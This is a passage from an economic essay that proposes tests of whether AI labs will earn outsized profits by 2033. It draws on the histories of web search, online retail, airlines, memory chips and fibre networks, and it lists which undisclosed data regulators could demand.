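| Web search | Google lost $15 million on revenue of $19 million in 2000 | Its operating profit was 35% of $23.7 billion in revenue in 2009 |
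| Online retail | Amazon lost $1.4 billion on sales of $2.8 billion in 2000 | Its operating profit was $36.9 billion in 2023 |
| Airlines | The industry expected a third year of returns above its cost of capital in 2017 | It expects a return of 4.3% in 2026, against a cost of 8.5% |
| Memory chips | Micron kept 29% of its revenue as net profit in 1995 | It lost more than it earned from 1996 to 2012 |
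| Fibre networks | Investors valued Global Crossing at over $40 billion in early 2000 | It went bankrupt in January 2002 |

A test of market share can reject winner-takes-most too early. In 2000, it would have ruled out the pattern in web search, which then looked like a commodity. AltaVista, Excite and others had already risen and faded, and Yahoo had just hired Google to supply its search results. A US court later found that Google handled 89% of general searches in 2020.

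Researchers have already made a mistake in the other direction about AI. Korinek and Vipra described a single clear leader in their first draft, in September 2023, but had to describe fierce competition in the version they published 14 months later.

Amazon would have failed the kind of test proposed here. A seven-year test of its return on capital, starting with its share listing in 1997, would have ended in 2003 with total losses of about $3 billion, and would have rejected a claim that looks right today. The test would have been less wrong about online retail itself, since two-thirds of Amazon's operating profit in 2023 came from its cloud business. A lab that fails the test in 2033 could likewise succeed later, perhaps by selling something else. The test can therefore refute only the claim that labs earn outsized profits by 2033.

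Airlines show why three or four good years are not enough. In December 2016, their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), forecast a 7.9% return on capital for 2017, above the 6.9% cost of capital. IATA (2016) said this would be the third year in a row, and the third in the industry's history, in which returns exceeded that cost. Pearce, IATA's chief economist, later added a fourth in the slides *Financial performance of the airline industry*.

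CBS News reported that American Airlines expected to have earned $19.2 billion before tax in four years, compared with $1 billion in total from 1978 to 2013. Mergers had left four airlines with over 80% of the US market. American's chief executive, Doug Parker, said, "I don't think we're ever going to lose money again."

American lost $8.9 billion in 2020, half of what it had earned in its six profitable years, according to AviationPros' *American Airlines Posts Record $8.9 Billion Annual Loss* (2021). Returns had already slipped before the pandemic, which nobody could have expected. IATA's *Industry Statistics* (2025) puts the industry's 2019 return at 5.8%, below the 2017 cost of capital. IATA (2026) expects record revenue and the fullest planes ever this year, but a return of only about half the cost of capital because fuel has become so expensive. In IATA's forecasts for 2016 to 2018,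 airlines beat their cost of capital by only one to three points, so a five-point threshold would not have given a false signal.

Memory chips would have been harder to judge, because a judgement in 1995 would have been too optimistic and one in 2012 too pessimistic. Micron's profit of $844 million in 1995 came from a shortage, and prices collapsed once new factories opened. By 2012 the industry looked hopeless, but two large rivals, Qimonda and Elpida, had gone bankrupt. Micron bought Elpida and earned nearly $50 billion in the next ten years.

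Micron is also a survivor, and investors in its industry as a whole did worse. The mark-up test therefore applies only after the compute shortage ends, and the return test includes failed labs.

The fibre boom shows why fast revenue growth, heavy investment and claims of soaring demand are weak evidence that a company will capture outsized value. Global Crossing's revenue grew from about $0.4 billion in 1998 to $3.8 billion in 2000, partly through acquisitions, and it invested enormous sums, but it would have failed any test of profit. The industry often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year, when it was roughly doubling each year.

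These trials support the thresholds only weakly, because thresholds are easier to choose when the outcomes are already known. All five industries are also famous because their outcomes were extreme, and AI labs may end up between those extremes.

### How the claim can become impossible to refute

The easiest way to shield the pattern from refutation is to call every loss an investment. If training never counts as a cost, a lab counts as profitable whenever customers pay more than the cost of serving them. WorldCom, the telephone company, did something similar illegally. In June 2002 it admitted recording $3.8 billion of ordinary network costs as investment, which made losses look like profits.

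Labs can legitimately call training an investment, because a model earns money after its training ends. But then they have to write off the cost over the model's useful life, and set the length of that life in advance. If rivals match a model within months, a year is a long estimate of its useful life.

People can also keep postponing the deadline for a test. Peterson cites a report that OpenAI privately projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Anyone can call those years an investment phase, and say the same of 2031 to 2035 if the losses continue. The return test therefore ends in 2033, whatever new models the labs are about to release.

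Choosing the measure after seeing the results also lets either side claim to be right. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7 billion, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and a net loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz uses the cash flow to call the company profitable, and a critic could use the net loss to call it a disaster. Both figures are poor guides. Cash flow may be positive because customers pay before the lab has to pay its suppliers, and the net loss came mostly from the rising value of the company's own shares. The best measure is operating profit after stock-based compensation, with one-off charges such as donations listed separately.

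The list of labs has to stay fixed too. If every independent lab fails and Google prospers, someone could count Google's search advertising as AI profit, or drop the failures and call the survivor typical. The safest rule is to name the labs now and count only the profit a parent company reports from its AI models.

Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by calling every profit temporary or the result of a shortage. If labs pass the return test through 2033, with at least one year of plentiful compute, sceptics should accept that the profit has lasted.

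### Data that outsiders lack

Two of the six tests need figures that no lab publishes, and a third depends on contracts that are mostly secret. If the information for a test stays secret, the result is "unknown", which neither side should count as evidence for its view.

| Missing data | What it would settle | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Split of compute between training and serving | The mark-up | The labs' auditors, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
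| Tokens sold, with revenue and cost per token | The mark-up and the premium | The SEC |
| Compute delivered and in use | Whether a shortage has ended | The SEC, or the cloud companies |
| Prices and renewal terms in compute contracts | The suppliers' share | The SEC and competition authorities |
| Payments to cloud marketplaces | Whether labs' revenues are comparable | The SEC, or the cloud companies |
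| Revenue and costs of Google's models | Market share and the group's return | Alphabet, or competition authorities |
| What customers gain | The labs' share of the total gain | Economists, through surveys and experiments |

Strauss and O'Reilly argue that the SEC could already get some of this information. Its rules require companies to file the contracts on which their business substantially depends, yet by early November Anthropic had not filed its agreements to buy compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For token data, they cite the precedent of oil and gas producers, which must report how much they extract, the average price they receive and their average production cost, all under common definitions. Labs would first need a common definition of a token.

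Suppliers' accounts won't provide the missing information. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals. A competition authority could ask for the contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission already has the necessary power, which it used in January 2024 to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It would need to ask again when the contracts come up for renewal.
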